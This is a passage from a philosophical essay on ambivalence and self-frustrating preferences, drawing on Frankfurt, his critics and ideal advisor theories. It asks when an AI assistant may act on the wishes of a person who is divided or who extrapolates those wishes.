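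Yudkowsky's banana is a self-frustrating case. Your preference between the two options depends on which one you get, so no single ranking matches what you would prefer in both outcomes, and an extrapolation that predicts you correctly has to include both preferences. You are not indifferent, because you complain. The options are not incomparable, because you have a definite preference whether or not you get the banana. Your preferences do not form a cycle, because there are only two options and your preference between them is consistent within each outcome.

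It matters that the wish itself changes. In Death in Damascus, a standard example in decision theory, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo and believes that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting there. Once he decides on Damascus, Aleppo looks safer, and if he switches to Aleppo, Damascus looks safer. He wants to stay alive throughout, and only his evidence about where Death is keeps changing. Philosophers call this decision-instability, and Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that a sufficiently cautious person facing it can take a safe third option if there is one. An AI could solve the man's problem by finding out where Death was waiting, but the banana eater could still complain even if the AI knew everything about them.

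Hare and Hedden examine how such choices affect advice, discussing theories on which what you ought to do, given your beliefs, can depend on what you believe you are about to do. Suppose an adviser always recommends the option that you will prefer afterward. If you expect to take the banana, the adviser tells you to leave it, and once you expect to leave it, the adviser tells you to take it. An AI that based its decision on your predicted regret would go back and forth in the same way.

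Bykvist thinks there is a way out. He sets out a person's attitudes in a grid, using positive numbers for favoring something, negative numbers for disfavoring it and 0 for neutrality. His model is about whole lives, but it also works as a toy model of the banana:

| | Attitude to having the banana | Attitude to not having it |
|---|---|---|
| If you get it | −2 | 0 |
| If you don't get it | 5 | −6 |

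In each row, you prefer the other outcome. Bykvist proposes ignoring what you would think of the outcome you didn't get, and comparing only how you would feel about each outcome while living with it. Those are the numbers on the diagonal, −2 and −6. You would mildly dislike having the banana and strongly dislike going without it, so the AI should give it to you. If you rated having it −8, the AI should withhold it, although your preferences would reverse in the same way.

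The proposal requires comparing the feelings of two possible versions of one person, only one of whom will ever exist. Bykvist answers that we make harder comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also shows that judging lives only by a person's preferences between them gives absurd results. Suppose you would find two lives equally good whichever you led, but you would detest both while leading the first and love both while leading the second. By that standard, the two lives are equally good for you. So when a person is indifferent between two options, an AI should check that they will be equally content with either before it tosses a coin.

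Bykvist's method is a way to judge which outcome would be better for a person. It's less clear that it restores an AI's warrant to act, because the banana eater will still object to what the AI did, even though she would have objected more strongly to the alternative.

Better information removes some reversals but not all. Bykvist allows that a bachelor may lose interest in marrying if he learns that he wouldn't want to be married once he was. This removes the reversal if he wants marriage only on condition that he goes on wanting it. But someone whose ideal is honesty wants to be honest even in a future where he has stopped caring about it, and someone who holds marriage sacred can want it just as unconditionally.

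The widow would object whether or not she had the treatment, but she could object to a loss without preferring the alternative. Her case therefore leaves open which condition she is in. If she would want her grief back after the treatment, and would want the treatment if she had gone without it, her preference is self-frustrating. If she would mourn what she had given up but still have no ranking of the two outcomes, she has strong mixed feelings and a gap in her preferences.

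### Deciding whether to move abroad

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks whether a decision to emigrate should follow your present values or the ones you would have in the new country. Suppose Marta, a nurse in Manchester, has a job offer from a hospital in Toronto. She has told her AI assistant that she can't decide, and the assistant could accept the offer for her before it expires.

The assistant could begin by asking Marta whether she would go if she were given £200 toward her moving costs. If she says yes, she was indifferent or very close to it. She prefers accepting the offer with the £200, and without the £200 either answer would suit her.

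If she says that £200 is beside the point, she isn't indifferent. The assistant can raise the figure, and may find that nothing under £30,000 would make Toronto better than Manchester for her. It can also ask her to rate what draws her to Toronto and what puts her off it. Ratings of 5 and 5 would mean she could lose something important either way, while 1 and 1 would mean Toronto doesn't excite or worry her much. She may have a gap in both cases, but the assistant has much more reason not to fill it casually when both ratings are high.

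A cycle requires at least three options. Suppose a hospital in Dublin also wants to hire Marta. She prefers Toronto to Dublin, and Dublin to Manchester, because the work is more interesting. But when she compares Toronto with Manchester directly, she thinks of her parents and the eight-hour flight, and prefers to stay in Manchester. If she would pay £50 for each change of plan, she could switch from Manchester to Dublin, from Dublin to Toronto, and from Toronto back to Manchester, ending up with her original plan and £150 less. An assistant that asked only about Toronto and Manchester would have concluded that she clearly preferred to stay.

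None of these questions would reveal a self-frustrating wish, because they all concern what Marta prefers now. The assistant would have to predict how she would feel after a few years in each place. It might find that in Toronto she would come to value being near her family and wish she had stayed, and that in Manchester she would grow restless and wish she had gone. She could also have a gap, since she might have no ranking now and still form opposite rankings in the two cities later. Suppose the assistant also predicts that she would like her life in Toronto fairly well and would be unhappy in Manchester. By Bykvist's method Toronto is better for her, even though she would sometimes wish there that nobody had accepted the offer.

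## Frankfurt on ambivalence, and his critics

Marta's assistant could measure how much she wants to go to Toronto and how much she wants to stay without learning how she regards those wishes. She might be ashamed of her wish to stay and see it as mere cowardice, or she might stand by both wishes. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built his account of the will on this difference. In his terms, Marta could be ambivalent only if she stands by both wishes.

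### Desires about desires

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are for things or actions, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some first-order desire. A therapist who treats addicts has a second-order desire if he wants to feel their craving in order to understand it. Frankfurt called the desire that actually moves a person to act that person's will. Someone who wants a particular first-order desire to be their will has a second-order volition. The therapist doesn't have one for the craving, because he doesn't want it to make him take the drug.

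Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug and also wants to stay off it. He hates his addiction, struggles against it, and wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that he is moved by "a force other than his own" (Frankfurt's 1971 paper, quoted in course notes from Pomona College). His will isn't free, because the desire he acts on is not the one he wants to act on. Frankfurt contrasted him with the wanton, who may have the same two desires but has no preference about which prevails.

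The unwilling addict is in severe conflict, but he isn't ambivalent, because he has sided against his craving. This makes him fairly easy to help. Suppose he tells an AI to block his dealer's number and then, at midnight, orders it to unblock the number. He endorses only the first instruction, however strong his craving is when he gives the second.

In his Tanner lectures at Stanford, *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2004) went further. He rejected the view, held by some philosophers, that wanting something always gives a person at least a weak reason to get it. He thought a desire only presents a person with the problem of whether to identify with it. People who identify with a desire accept it as their own and give it some place among their priorities, perhaps a very low one, while people who reject it give it no place at all. He imagined a father who has a sudden, inexplicable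 impulse to shoot the son he loves. Frankfurt thought it absurd to say that the father has a weak reason to fire, which stronger reasons outweigh.

An AI that followed Frankfurt would therefore give no weight to any desire the person had rejected, rather than adding up all of the person's desires. By contrast, a muddled wish loses only some of its influence under the 2004 rules that Yudkowsky partly withdrew, and some formal methods treat meta-preferences as further weights in the calculation.

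A person can identify with a desire without being enthusiastic about it. Frankfurt allowed that people may accept a desire with weary resignation, and lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare add that people may identify with a desire they consider trivial. So the widow's wish for relief can be her own even if she doesn't admire it.

### Where the checking stops

Frankfurt's critics soon asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority. It is another desire, and a person could be conflicted about it too. If a third-order desire has to endorse it, the same question arises about the third, and so on without end. Frankfurt had written that a "decisive commitment" ends the series. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson replied that simply refusing to go any higher is arbitrary. Peeters quotes the passage in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*.

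Frankfurt answered in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988, first published in 1987). He compared the person to someone checking a sum, who could go on forever because every check might contain a mistake. At some point she may decide that further checks aren't worth making, and that decision covers all the checks she could still have made. In the same way, a person can stop examining her desires without being arbitrary when she finds no conflict that disturbs her.

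An ambivalent person can't stop in this way. If an AI asked the widow whether she wants to want relief, she might say yes, because she has children to look after, and also no, because wanting relief feels like leaving her husband. Asking how she feels about those answers could produce the same division. So an AI can't assume it will find her real wish by going up another level.

Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt’s concept of identification*, objects that the absence of conflict is not enough to make a decision well founded. Someone might form a desire, have no doubts about it, and explain only that he feels like it. Frankfurt can accept the example, because he held that people may identify with a desire for no reason. On his view, the man lacks a justification, but the desire is still fully his. An AI helping him could therefore be clear about what he wishes and have good grounds for thinking the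 wish silly.

### Ambivalence as a disease of the will

In the 1987 essay, Frankfurt distinguished two kinds of conflict between desires. Chen illustrates the milder kind with someone who wants to see a film and to play football, and can do one now and the other later. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man had the more serious kind. He both loved and hated his father, and couldn't resolve the conflict by acting on one feeling now and the other later. Frankfurt wrote that a person in such a conflict is fighting more than forces outside himself, because "he himself is divided".

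Frankfurt gave his fullest description of ambivalence in a 1992 address, *The Faintest Passion*. Swindell (2010), in *Ambivalence*, quotes its central passage. An ambivalent person leans both ways, and his attitude toward these leanings is unsettled. He neither prefers one alternative nor likes them equally. This resembles the gap in Kay's preferences between the beach and the painting course. But Kay could have such a gap and be calm about it, while Frankfurt's ambivalent person also has opposed tendencies within his will and could take up either only by turning against the other.

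Frankfurt called ambivalence a disease of the will, and its opposite, wholeheartedness, the will's health. His main reason, in a passage that Chen cites, was that a divided person can't effectively pursue or attain their goals. If the widow begins the treatment, abandons it and begins again, she may end up with neither relief nor her grief intact. Even if she kept to one course, she would be acting against something she stands behind.

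The medical language makes ambivalence sound rarer than Frankfurt believed it was. In the Tanner lectures he treated it as one of the drawbacks of being able to reflect on ourselves, and thought that except in extreme forms it was too common to count as pathological. He said people are often so divided about what they love that we can say only that part of them loves it and part of them does not. To keep the discussion simple, he then stipulated that the lovers in his lecture were never ambivalent, which an AI could not assume about the real people it served.

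A person can be wholehearted and still have a desire he has rejected. Frankfurt held that once he decides against the desire, it becomes external to him. The widow could therefore be wholehearted about the treatment and still cry in the waiting room. If an AI took her tears as proof that she was ambivalent, it would be treating a desire she had disowned as still her own.

A person also can't become wholehearted just by deciding to. In 1987 Frankfurt relied on the idea of a decision, but by 1992 he described wholeheartedness as a kind of satisfaction with oneself, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. The Tanner lectures apply the same point to love, which people may be able to encourage or discourage indirectly but can't start or stop by choice. Elsewhere, Frankfurt compared deciding to care about something with deciding to give up smoking, because neither decision guarantees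 the result.

This limits what an AI can achieve by pressing a divided person for an answer. The widow may choose "yes" on a form, and her choice may have legal force, but she could be just as torn afterward. An AI might try to make her wholehearted indirectly, for instance by surrounding her with cheerful former patients, but it would then be creating the will that was supposed to authorize its help.

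### From a divided will to holding back

Frankfurt did not argue that anyone should withhold help from ambivalent people. He was writing about a person's own agency, and about what makes someone free and responsible. But his account supplies most of the materials for such an argument:

1. An AI's warrant to act on a matter comes from what the person really wants there, which means the desires she identifies with and not every desire she has.
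2. An ambivalent person has not settled what she really wants on that matter.
3. There is therefore no settled will for the AI to carry out.
4. So her wishes give the AI no warrant to act on that matter.

The Tanner lectures offer some support for the first premise. In them, Frankfurt compared the authority that guides a person's choices with political authority, and said its legitimacy can come only from "the will of the governed". He meant the person's authority over herself, but an AI acting for her would seem to need at least as good a basis. The second premise draws on the 1992 address, where he described an ambivalent person's will as unformed.

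The argument can also apply to idealized wishes. In a footnote to the lectures, Frankfurt left open whether what matters to people depends on what they care about now or on what they would care about if they were properly acquainted with it, and he thought his theory could accommodate either answer. If the second is right, the AI should ask whether the widow would still be divided once she was properly acquainted with both things she wants. Frankfurt expected that learning more would often show people which of two things they love more, but he allowed in another footnote that some conflicts within a person may be irreducible. Such a person would have to separate one part of herself radically from the other or go on living in turmoil.

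The argument is weakest where it moves from an unsettled will to the absence of any warrant. Frankfurt described ambivalence in two ways that have different consequences for a helper. If the widow's will is unformed, she has given the AI no instruction, but if she is on both sides of her conflict, she has given it two and backs both. In the second case, her wish for relief has an authority that the addict's craving lacks, so the AI's warrant to treat her is disputed rather than missing. The argument also counts against leaving her untreated, since she has no settled will in favor of that either. The fourth step supports withholding treatment only if inaction needs less authorization than action, and Frankfurt's account of the will doesn't establish that.

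### Which part of the will is divided

Swindell thinks that Frankfurt confused two problems. The first, which Swindell calls a failure of identifying, is being unable to decide whether to accept a desire as one's own at all. The second, a failure of willing, is accepting two desires but being unable to decide which should move one now. In Swindell's view, Frankfurt describes ambivalence sometimes as the first and sometimes as the second.

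Swindell's main example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must kill his daughter Iphigenia or fail the army he leads. He identifies with both desires and can't rank them. He doesn't doubt that his love for his daughter is his own, or that he cares about his men. Her everyday example is a man who wants to raise children well and devote himself intensely to his career. He accepts both ambitions, but satisfying either would interfere with the other.

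The distinction affects what an AI should try to find out. Suppose a student can't tell whether her wish to become a doctor is her own or only her parents'. An AI that helped her apply to medical school might serve a desire she will later disown. The man who wants both children and a career has no such doubt. An AI that gave him either would serve a wish he accepts, though he would lose something else he accepts. The widow also disowns neither of her wishes, so the claim that she has no will for an AI to carry out is harder to defend.

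Frankfurt has a partial reply, because he had already distinguished conflicts about how to order desires from conflicts about whether to accept a desire. He could say that the man with two ambitions only has a scheduling problem. That might be right if the man can still have children at forty. But Agamemnon identifies with both of his desires, and no schedule would let him both sacrifice his daughter and spare her. Frankfurt discussed this case, and thought that Agamemnon was forced to betray himself because both loves were equally part of his nature. So Frankfurt evidently believed that a person could fully accept two desires and still be divided in the way that worried him.

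Swindell agrees with Frankfurt that ambivalence is a structure of the will and not a feeling. Being torn usually feels a certain way, but regret and temptation can feel much the same, and someone could be ambivalent without that feeling. For an AI, then, distress is poor evidence of ambivalence, since a calm person may be ambivalent and the unwilling addict is in agony without being ambivalent.

Chen would relax the theory differently, by separating identification from wholeheartedness. Someone identifies weakly with a desire if she takes part in it and endorses it as her own while still in conflict about it, and strongly if she does so without conflict. Chen argues that weak identification is enough for a person to own a desire and act on it freely, and that she acts more freely the more strongly she identifies. If an AI's warrant followed the same pattern, the widow's wish for relief would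 give the AI some warrant despite her reservations, and more if they faded. This avoids the abrupt jump from full authority to none. It doesn't settle her case, though, because she may identify just as strongly with her wish to keep her grief.

### Whether ambivalence is a fault

A more direct challenge comes from Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, who argue that being ambivalent is sometimes the right response. They define it by two conditions. A person is ambivalent about whether p if

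- she desires that p and also desires that not-p, and
- she judges neither that p would be better nor that not-p would be better.

A recovering addict who still craves the drug meets the first condition but not the second, because he judges that it would be best not to take it. Someone facing a delicious, unhealthy éclair may meet both: she wants to eat it, wants not to eat it, and can't decide which would be better. If she flips a coin and eats it, Feldman and Hazlett still count her as ambivalent, because she still has no opinion about which option was better.

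Feldman and Hazlett's central case is a person thinking about whether to have a child. She wants to nurture someone from the start of their life, but she also wants to sleep through the night and go on unplanned vacations. She may also worry about what sort of life the child would have. They argue that it is fitting for her both to want a child and to want not to have one, because it is fitting to desire something if it is good, and each option is good in some respects and bad in others. The argument doesn't extend to inconsistent beliefs, because a statement and its denial can't both be true. It also doesn't support inconsistent verdicts about which option is best, because two incompatible options can't both be best.

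A skeptic might deny that these desires conflict. The philosopher Frank Jackson described someone who would like wine with dinner but goes without because he has logic exercises to mark afterward. Jackson thought that this person ranks marking without wine first, wine without marking second, and an evening with neither last. The "desire for wine" is then only the preference for the second option over the third, and an AI could easily represent the whole ranking in a utility function. Feldman and Hazlett accept that some apparent conflicts may be like this, but they reply that the person considering a child has no first choice, so there is no such ranking to discover.

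Feldman and Hazlett also reject the philosopher Patricia Greenspan's defense of mixed emotions, which holds that an emotion can be appropriate when there are adequate reasons for it, whatever the reasons against it. They think this makes an ambivalent person look inattentive, like a diner who wants foie gras only when he isn't thinking about the goose. But the person considering a child has thought about everything on both sides and still wants both.

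Feldman and Hazlett list four situations in which it seems reasonable for her to leave the conflict unresolved. The options may seem equally good, or there may seem to be no fact about which is better. She may be unable to tell which is better, and nobody could reasonably expect her to. Or she may have reason to think that one option would change her values, which leaves her without a stable standard for judging it. Better information would help most when she can't tell which option is better. It could leave the other three situations unchanged, so a person with a well-informed extrapolated volition might still have good reason not to resolve her conflict.

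Feldman and Hazlett then argue against Frankfurt that becoming wholehearted can make such a person worse off. If she sides with having a child and dismisses her other desire as mere fear, she still has that desire, but now it feels alien to her. They see no reason to think this is better than being torn, and suspect it may feel worse. Someone committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line would betray one of her values by siding entirely against it. And someone who is torn may think that wholehearted people have overlooked one side of the question.

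Frankfurt's lectures answer some of this well. He distinguished between judging something valuable and caring about it, and pointed out that people reasonably take no interest in many things they know to be valuable. A woman who wholeheartedly wants no children can still see what is good about having them. She also doesn't have to treat one desire as alien because she chose another over it. Identifying with a desire means giving it some place among one's priorities, even a low one. The man with two ambitions could put his children first and his career second without disowning his career.

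The two definitions also differ. Feldman and Hazlett define ambivalence partly by the lack of a judgment about what would be better. Frankfurt's wholehearted person needs to know where she stands, but he didn't think this had to follow from a judgment about what is best. A woman might have no idea whether having a child would be better, yet find that she wants one and that nothing in her resists. She would be irresolute in Feldman and Hazlett's sense but wholehearted in Frankfurt's. An AI that asked her only which option was better would wrongly conclude that she had no settled will.

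These replies don't help with a person who stands by two commitments and can't rank them. Here the disagreement is fairly narrow. Frankfurt admitted that it can be reasonable to feel drawn in several directions, and that accepting ambivalence may be wise. He denied only that ambivalence is ever desirable for its own sake. Feldman and Hazlett answer that he makes it sound exceptional and painful, when it is often an ordinary response to a choice with something good on each side.

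Other philosophers go further and deny that ambivalence threatens agency at all. They say that a will works properly when it responds well to a person's reasons, and that nobody can tell from its unity alone whether it does. They also use the example of Agamemnon, who appalls many readers of the play because, having chosen, he seems to throw himself into killing his daughter. A father who gave the order but remained divided about it would be responding to something that the wholehearted father had stopped seeing, so in that situation wholeheartedness is the defect. They can still allow that a man who has ended an affair should try to be wholehearted about his marriage, because his reasons favor the marriage.

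Frankfurt could answer that this changes the subject. He was asking what makes a desire the person's own, and a wicked or insensitive desire can be entirely someone's own. That answer is fair, but it makes the disease metaphor harder to justify. If unity shows only whose desire it is, a lack of unity isn't by itself a reason to treat the person as unwell.

### Acting while divided

Frankfurt's practical complaint about ambivalence was that it prevents people from getting what they want. Razinsky (2020), in *Defeated Ambivalence*, thinks extreme examples have misled philosophers. The main one is Buridan's ass, which in one version of the story dies of hunger and thirst because it stands exactly between hay and water. She treats such paralysis as a marginal form of ambivalence. In the usual form, a person holds two attitudes as opposed to each other, and this opposition is itself a rational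 connection between them.

Razinsky also finds a tension in Frankfurt's account. He insisted that real ambivalence belongs to a person who fully has both attitudes, unlike a wanton, who is merely moved by impulses. Yet he also described the ambivalent person's will as unformed. She thinks this undermines the first claim, because the two attitudes then seem to cancel each other out and leave nobody who holds them.

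Razinsky's main example is Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, in which God's finger and Adam's almost meet. She suggests that Michelangelo may have wanted both to propose that God touches human beings and to avoid proposing it, and that the painting fulfilled both desires. This is speculation, but the possibility is enough for her argument. She adds that he might have been disappointed with the fresco both for showing too much of a touch and for showing too little.

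A helper could look for actions of this kind. The widow might take the treatment and also ask the AI to help her hold a gathering every year on her husband's birthday. The partial treatment, which only dulls her grief, might satisfy neither wish very well. But Razinsky doesn't claim that both attitudes can be expressed together in every conflict. She thinks that in tragic cases, people may deliberate for so long that they lose their hold on both attitudes, and their recurring thoughts become little more than obsessions. Frankfurt's complaint describes these people well, but not Michelangelo.

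Some philosophers believe that a person can be wholeheartedly ambivalent. On this view, a fragmented self harms people, and someone can avoid this by making her conflict an intelligible part of her life story. An emigrant might say that for thirty years she has wanted both to go home and to stay, and that she wouldn't recognize herself without both wishes. She isn't restless about being divided, which seems to be all that Frankfurt's notion of satisfaction requires. He could reply that she is wholehearted about being torn but still not about where to live. Both descriptions seem correct. An AI serving her would have a clear instruction not to cure her homesickness, but none about whether to buy her a ticket home.

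People who are trying to change are a harder case for Frankfurt. Payne (2026), in *Can Aspirants Love Themselves?*, takes up Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, the slow process of growing out of one set of values and into another. An aspiring person has to work through conflicts between her old and new values, so she isn't wholehearted. Frankfurt equated loving oneself with loving wholeheartedly what one loves. It would follow that she doesn't love herself, although trying to become better looks like a way of doing so. Frankfurt might say that she is at least wholehearted about wanting to change. That is true of some aspiring people, but others are also ambivalent about the change itself.

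A different worry is that Frankfurt's cure for ambivalence resembles the Rat Man's illness. David Velleman argued that the Rat Man's trouble came from disowning his hatred of his father, and that he needed to accept it as his own. Frankfurt's lectures are open to this criticism because they describe people putting up barriers of repression against the desires they reject. In *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, Davenport (2015) argues that criticism of this kind misses the best version of Frankfurt's view, which comes from his earlier work, but agrees that Frankfurt didn't clearly distinguish wholeheartedness from repression. Until someone draws that distinction, an AI that encouraged its users to disown one side of a conflict could harm them.

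### Helping someone who stays torn

Feldman and Hazlett's argument matters most for how an AI describes a person. Suppose an AI extrapolates the wishes of someone who is ambivalent about having a child, and reports that she wants one. If both of her desires are fitting, the report is false, and further calculation would not make it true. An AI that relied on it might stop telling her about the advantages of staying childless. Frankfurt would also call the report false, because on his account nothing yet counts as what she really wants. He and his critics disagree about whether she is better off divided, but they agree that an AI should not describe her as undivided.

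The critics do make it easier to justify acting. If she asks the AI to book an appointment at a fertility clinic, it doesn't have to wait until she is sure. People act while they are ambivalent all the time, and her request can be a sensible decision by someone who expects to remain torn. Frankfurt's account may allow this as well, since she can be wholehearted about going to the clinic while she is divided about the child. The AI should ask whether she stands behind the request, which is a much easier question than whether she wants to be a mother. (If the request concerned suicide, an AI would have other reasons to refuse, even if she stood behind it.)

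But defending a torn person's right to act is different from defending an AI that acts on her behalf without being asked. The woman with the éclair still makes her own choice if she flips a coin, but not if an AI flips it and puts the éclair in front of her. The critics, like Frankfurt, are writing about people's own agency, so their arguments apply to a helper only with the added premise that the helper may act for her. The widow supplies that premise if she says, "Treat me, I'll never be certain." Without such a request, the critics can show that there is nothing wrong with her, but not that the AI may choose for her.

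## Whether reflection would remove the conflict

Frankfurt and his critics disagree about whether inner division is a defect, but both describe people who remain divided after thinking about it. A believer in extrapolation could reply that these people haven't thought for long enough. If more knowledge and reflection would eventually resolve every inner conflict, muddle would mean that the AI had stopped extrapolating too soon. The AI should then keep extrapolating until the widow's contradiction disappeared, and it would have no lasting conflict as a reason to hold back.

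### Conflicts that rest on mistakes

This hope draws on ideal advisor theories, on which a person's good is what an idealized version of them would advise. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) trace the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a man's future good as what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. Later versions rely on the idealized self's advice rather than its desires, because a fully informed person has different needs. For example, someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and wouldn't want to look it up, but would still advise her to.

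In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher David Sobel, who had earlier attacked these theories, gives a reason for consulting informed desires. Information gives people an accurate idea of what their options would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we would have her cleanse her palate between flavors and make sure she was equally hungry for each. We could do this without knowing beforehand which flavor ought to win.

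Many inner conflicts would end if the person knew more and reflected further. A second widow might want relief from grief but resist treatment because she believes it would blur her memories of her husband. If that belief is false, correcting it may end the conflict. A third widow might discover that what she took for loyalty was mostly fear of her in-laws' disapproval, and decide that she doesn't want to live by that fear.

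In a comment on the 2013 essay, Yudkowsky described how an AI might make such corrections. It would build a model that predicts a person's decisions, separate the person's values from their beliefs, replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. A man about to drink bleach because he thinks it is water would then choose water. The same procedure would end the second widow's conflict. But if someone's values conflict even when all their beliefs are true, running the model again will produce the same conflict.

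Sobel's rationale has a similar limit. It justifies giving people a better understanding of their options, but the first widow already understands hers about as well as anyone can. Understanding them better would reveal which option she prefers only if she prefers one of them.

Sobel was answering the philosopher David Enoch, who had asked why idealized desires should matter to someone who thinks desires make things good. We charge a watch's battery so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if there is a fact about whether the widow would be better off treated, and her wishes merely track it, then one of her conflicting wishes probably comes from missing something that reflection could find. But if her wishes are what make an outcome good for her, there may be nothing further to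 find.

### Making a volition consistent

Yudkowsky's comments on the essay also contain an argument that doesn't depend on correcting anyone's beliefs. He wrote that any rational agent needs a coherent utility function, and that deriving one from a messy model of a human being would take more than unlimited knowledge or a simulation of the person's future. His example was how people react to losses. A loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases, and people measure both from their current situation. Experimenters can exploit this to lead people into circular preferences. Yudkowsky concluded that "construing" a volition, his word for deriving it from the model, probably already requires converting these judgments about gains and losses into judgments about outcomes.

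Suppose a man values a garden at 6 and a short commute at 8, and counts every loss double. If he lives in the house with the garden, moving to the apartment near his work would mean losing 12 and gaining 8. If he lives in the apartment, moving to the house would mean losing 16 and gaining 6, so he prefers to stay wherever he already lives. Once the AI stops doubling his losses, the apartment is better by 8 to 6 wherever he starts. Yudkowsky would also have the construed volition keep an accurate model of the original man, so it would still account for how upset he would really be about leaving his garden.

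This correction is fairly easy to defend, because few people would insist, on reflection, that a garden is worth twice as much once they own it. But it shows only that a builder needs a consistent result, not that the person's own reflection would supply one. The widow has two values, and removing a bias about losses doesn't determine how to weigh them against each other. An AI that assigned the weights itself would have a consistent volition to work from, but the consistency would come from its designers.

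The argument also infers too quickly that the person's goals must be coherent if the AI's must be. Even if an AI needs a coherent utility function, that function can assign a low value to interfering in matters on which the person is torn. The AI would then be consistent even if the widow stayed just as divided. This reading fits better with Yudkowsky's view that an AI should act only where a volition is coherent.

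### Advisors who disagree

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that we can't define a person's well-being by what they would prefer if fully informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson set out four of his objections, the first of which is the "too many voices" problem. People's outlooks change over time, and so would the outlooks of their idealized selves. Each person therefore has many possible idealized selves to advise them, and these may disagree. Choosing one seems arbitrary, combining their views requires a way of making trade-offs, and the claim that they would all agree needs its own argument.

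Each advisor may be quite sure of its own advice, so this problem differs from the widow's. One idealized self of Marta the nurse might firmly recommend Toronto while another firmly recommends Manchester. In Yudkowsky's terms that is closer to spread than to muddle, but an AI that had to obey both advisors would be no better off.

Two more of Sobel's objections suggest that extra experience wouldn't make the advisors agree. He held that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent forty years in a monastery can't approach a career in politics as a newcomer would. One remedy is to imagine an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and remembers them all at the end. Sobel replied that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living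 it, and that the process might drive the advisor insane. His last objection was that an advisor who had known perfection might conclude that their ordinary self would be better off dead.

Yudkowsky thought the last objection arose because the advisor measured losses from its own high position, and that converting those judgments into judgments about outcomes would remove the objection. He also doubted that living a life always puts someone in the best position to judge it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, and he didn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. That seems right, but then somebody has to decide which experiences inform a person and which corrupt them. After the treatment, the widow might say she now sees her grief was pointless. She may have learned something, or she may have lost the ability to see what the grief was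 for, and the AI couldn't tell which from her further experience of being free from grief.

The philosopher Connie Rosati, who gave ideal advisor theories their name, raised a related problem in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates it with two lives, one of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. Rosati thought an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that there would be no stable personality left to prefer one life over the other. She also argued that people may not care what their advisors want. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of herself would like it.

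Norlin answers that Rosati hasn't shown such an advisor to be impossible, and that her arguments affect only theories that require complete information. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This makes the advisor easier to recognize as the same person, but it also gives us less reason to expect reflection to remove every conflict, because an advisor who knows no more than the widow could know may well be as torn as she is.

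Rosati also pointed out that people have ideals about what sort of person to be, and that these can conflict with what currently motivates them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of what motivates a person. An extrapolation that included these ideals could settle a conflict like the one in Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If someone's ideals also conflicted with each other, including them would add to the conflict.

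A more general reply to Sobel is that he asks for too much precision. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of his argument by the writer Gwern, identifies the key premise as the requirement that the method of judging lives never make a mistake. If the method can sometimes be wrong, most of the argument fails. Gwern describes a proposal by Stephen Campbell to compare lives two at a time and use points to break ties and cycles, which Campbell thought could be accurate without being perfectly precise. A commenter on the outline suggests that if some well-informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable for that person. This is a sensible way to understand the disagreement, but it means that full information can fail to settle which life is better.

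Some philosophers who are otherwise attracted to idealization think that even full information might not remove the conflict. People can use facts to work out how to get what they want, but if facts alone don't determine which of two ultimate aims matters more, knowing all the facts won't settle it. The order in which a person learns things may also affect where they end up. Marta might come out with different values if she spent a year with emigrants in Toronto and then a year caring for her father than if she did the two in reverse. Asking her which order she trusts won't help if she is divided about that as well. Asking her idealized self is circular, because each possible self may approve of the order that produced it.

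These philosophers don't conclude that extrapolation is useless. Marta's possible selves may disagree about Toronto and still all want her to tell her parents before she accepts the job, and an AI could rely on that agreement. Where those selves disagree, the philosophers think a person may have to make up her mind in a way that partly creates her values, which an AI could not do for her by predicting the result.

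### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that the problem of too many voices applies to personal CEV, the extrapolated volition of one individual. They reply with a model based on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. It would appoint some of them to a parliament, where they would vote on what to do and trade votes. Because no member has to live several lives, the model doesn't require amnesia. Yudkowsky called it the best model so far and said there was no such thing as too many voices, though an AI's hardware would limit how many it could simulate.

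A parliament for the widow might have three members and consider two proposals, giving her the treatment and selling the house she shared with her husband. Each number is how much a member would gain or lose if a proposal passed.

| | Treatment | Selling the house |
|---|---|---|
| Self A | +10 | −2 |
| Self B | −3 | +10 |
| Self C | −3 | −2 |

If the members vote on each proposal separately, both fail two to one. But A cares mostly about the treatment and B mostly about the house, so they can agree to vote for each other's proposals. Both then pass two to one. A gains 10 − 2 = 8, B gains 10 − 3 = 7, and C loses 5. The total is 10 points higher than if both proposals had failed, so the trade looks like an improvement.

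That conclusion depends on treating a point for C as equal to a point for A. If we multiply all of C's numbers by ten, C would still make the same choices, because each choice depends only on how C's own numbers compare with one another. A and B would still make the trade. But C now loses 50, and the total is 35 points lower than if nothing had passed. The AI can't determine from the members' choices which set of numbers is right.

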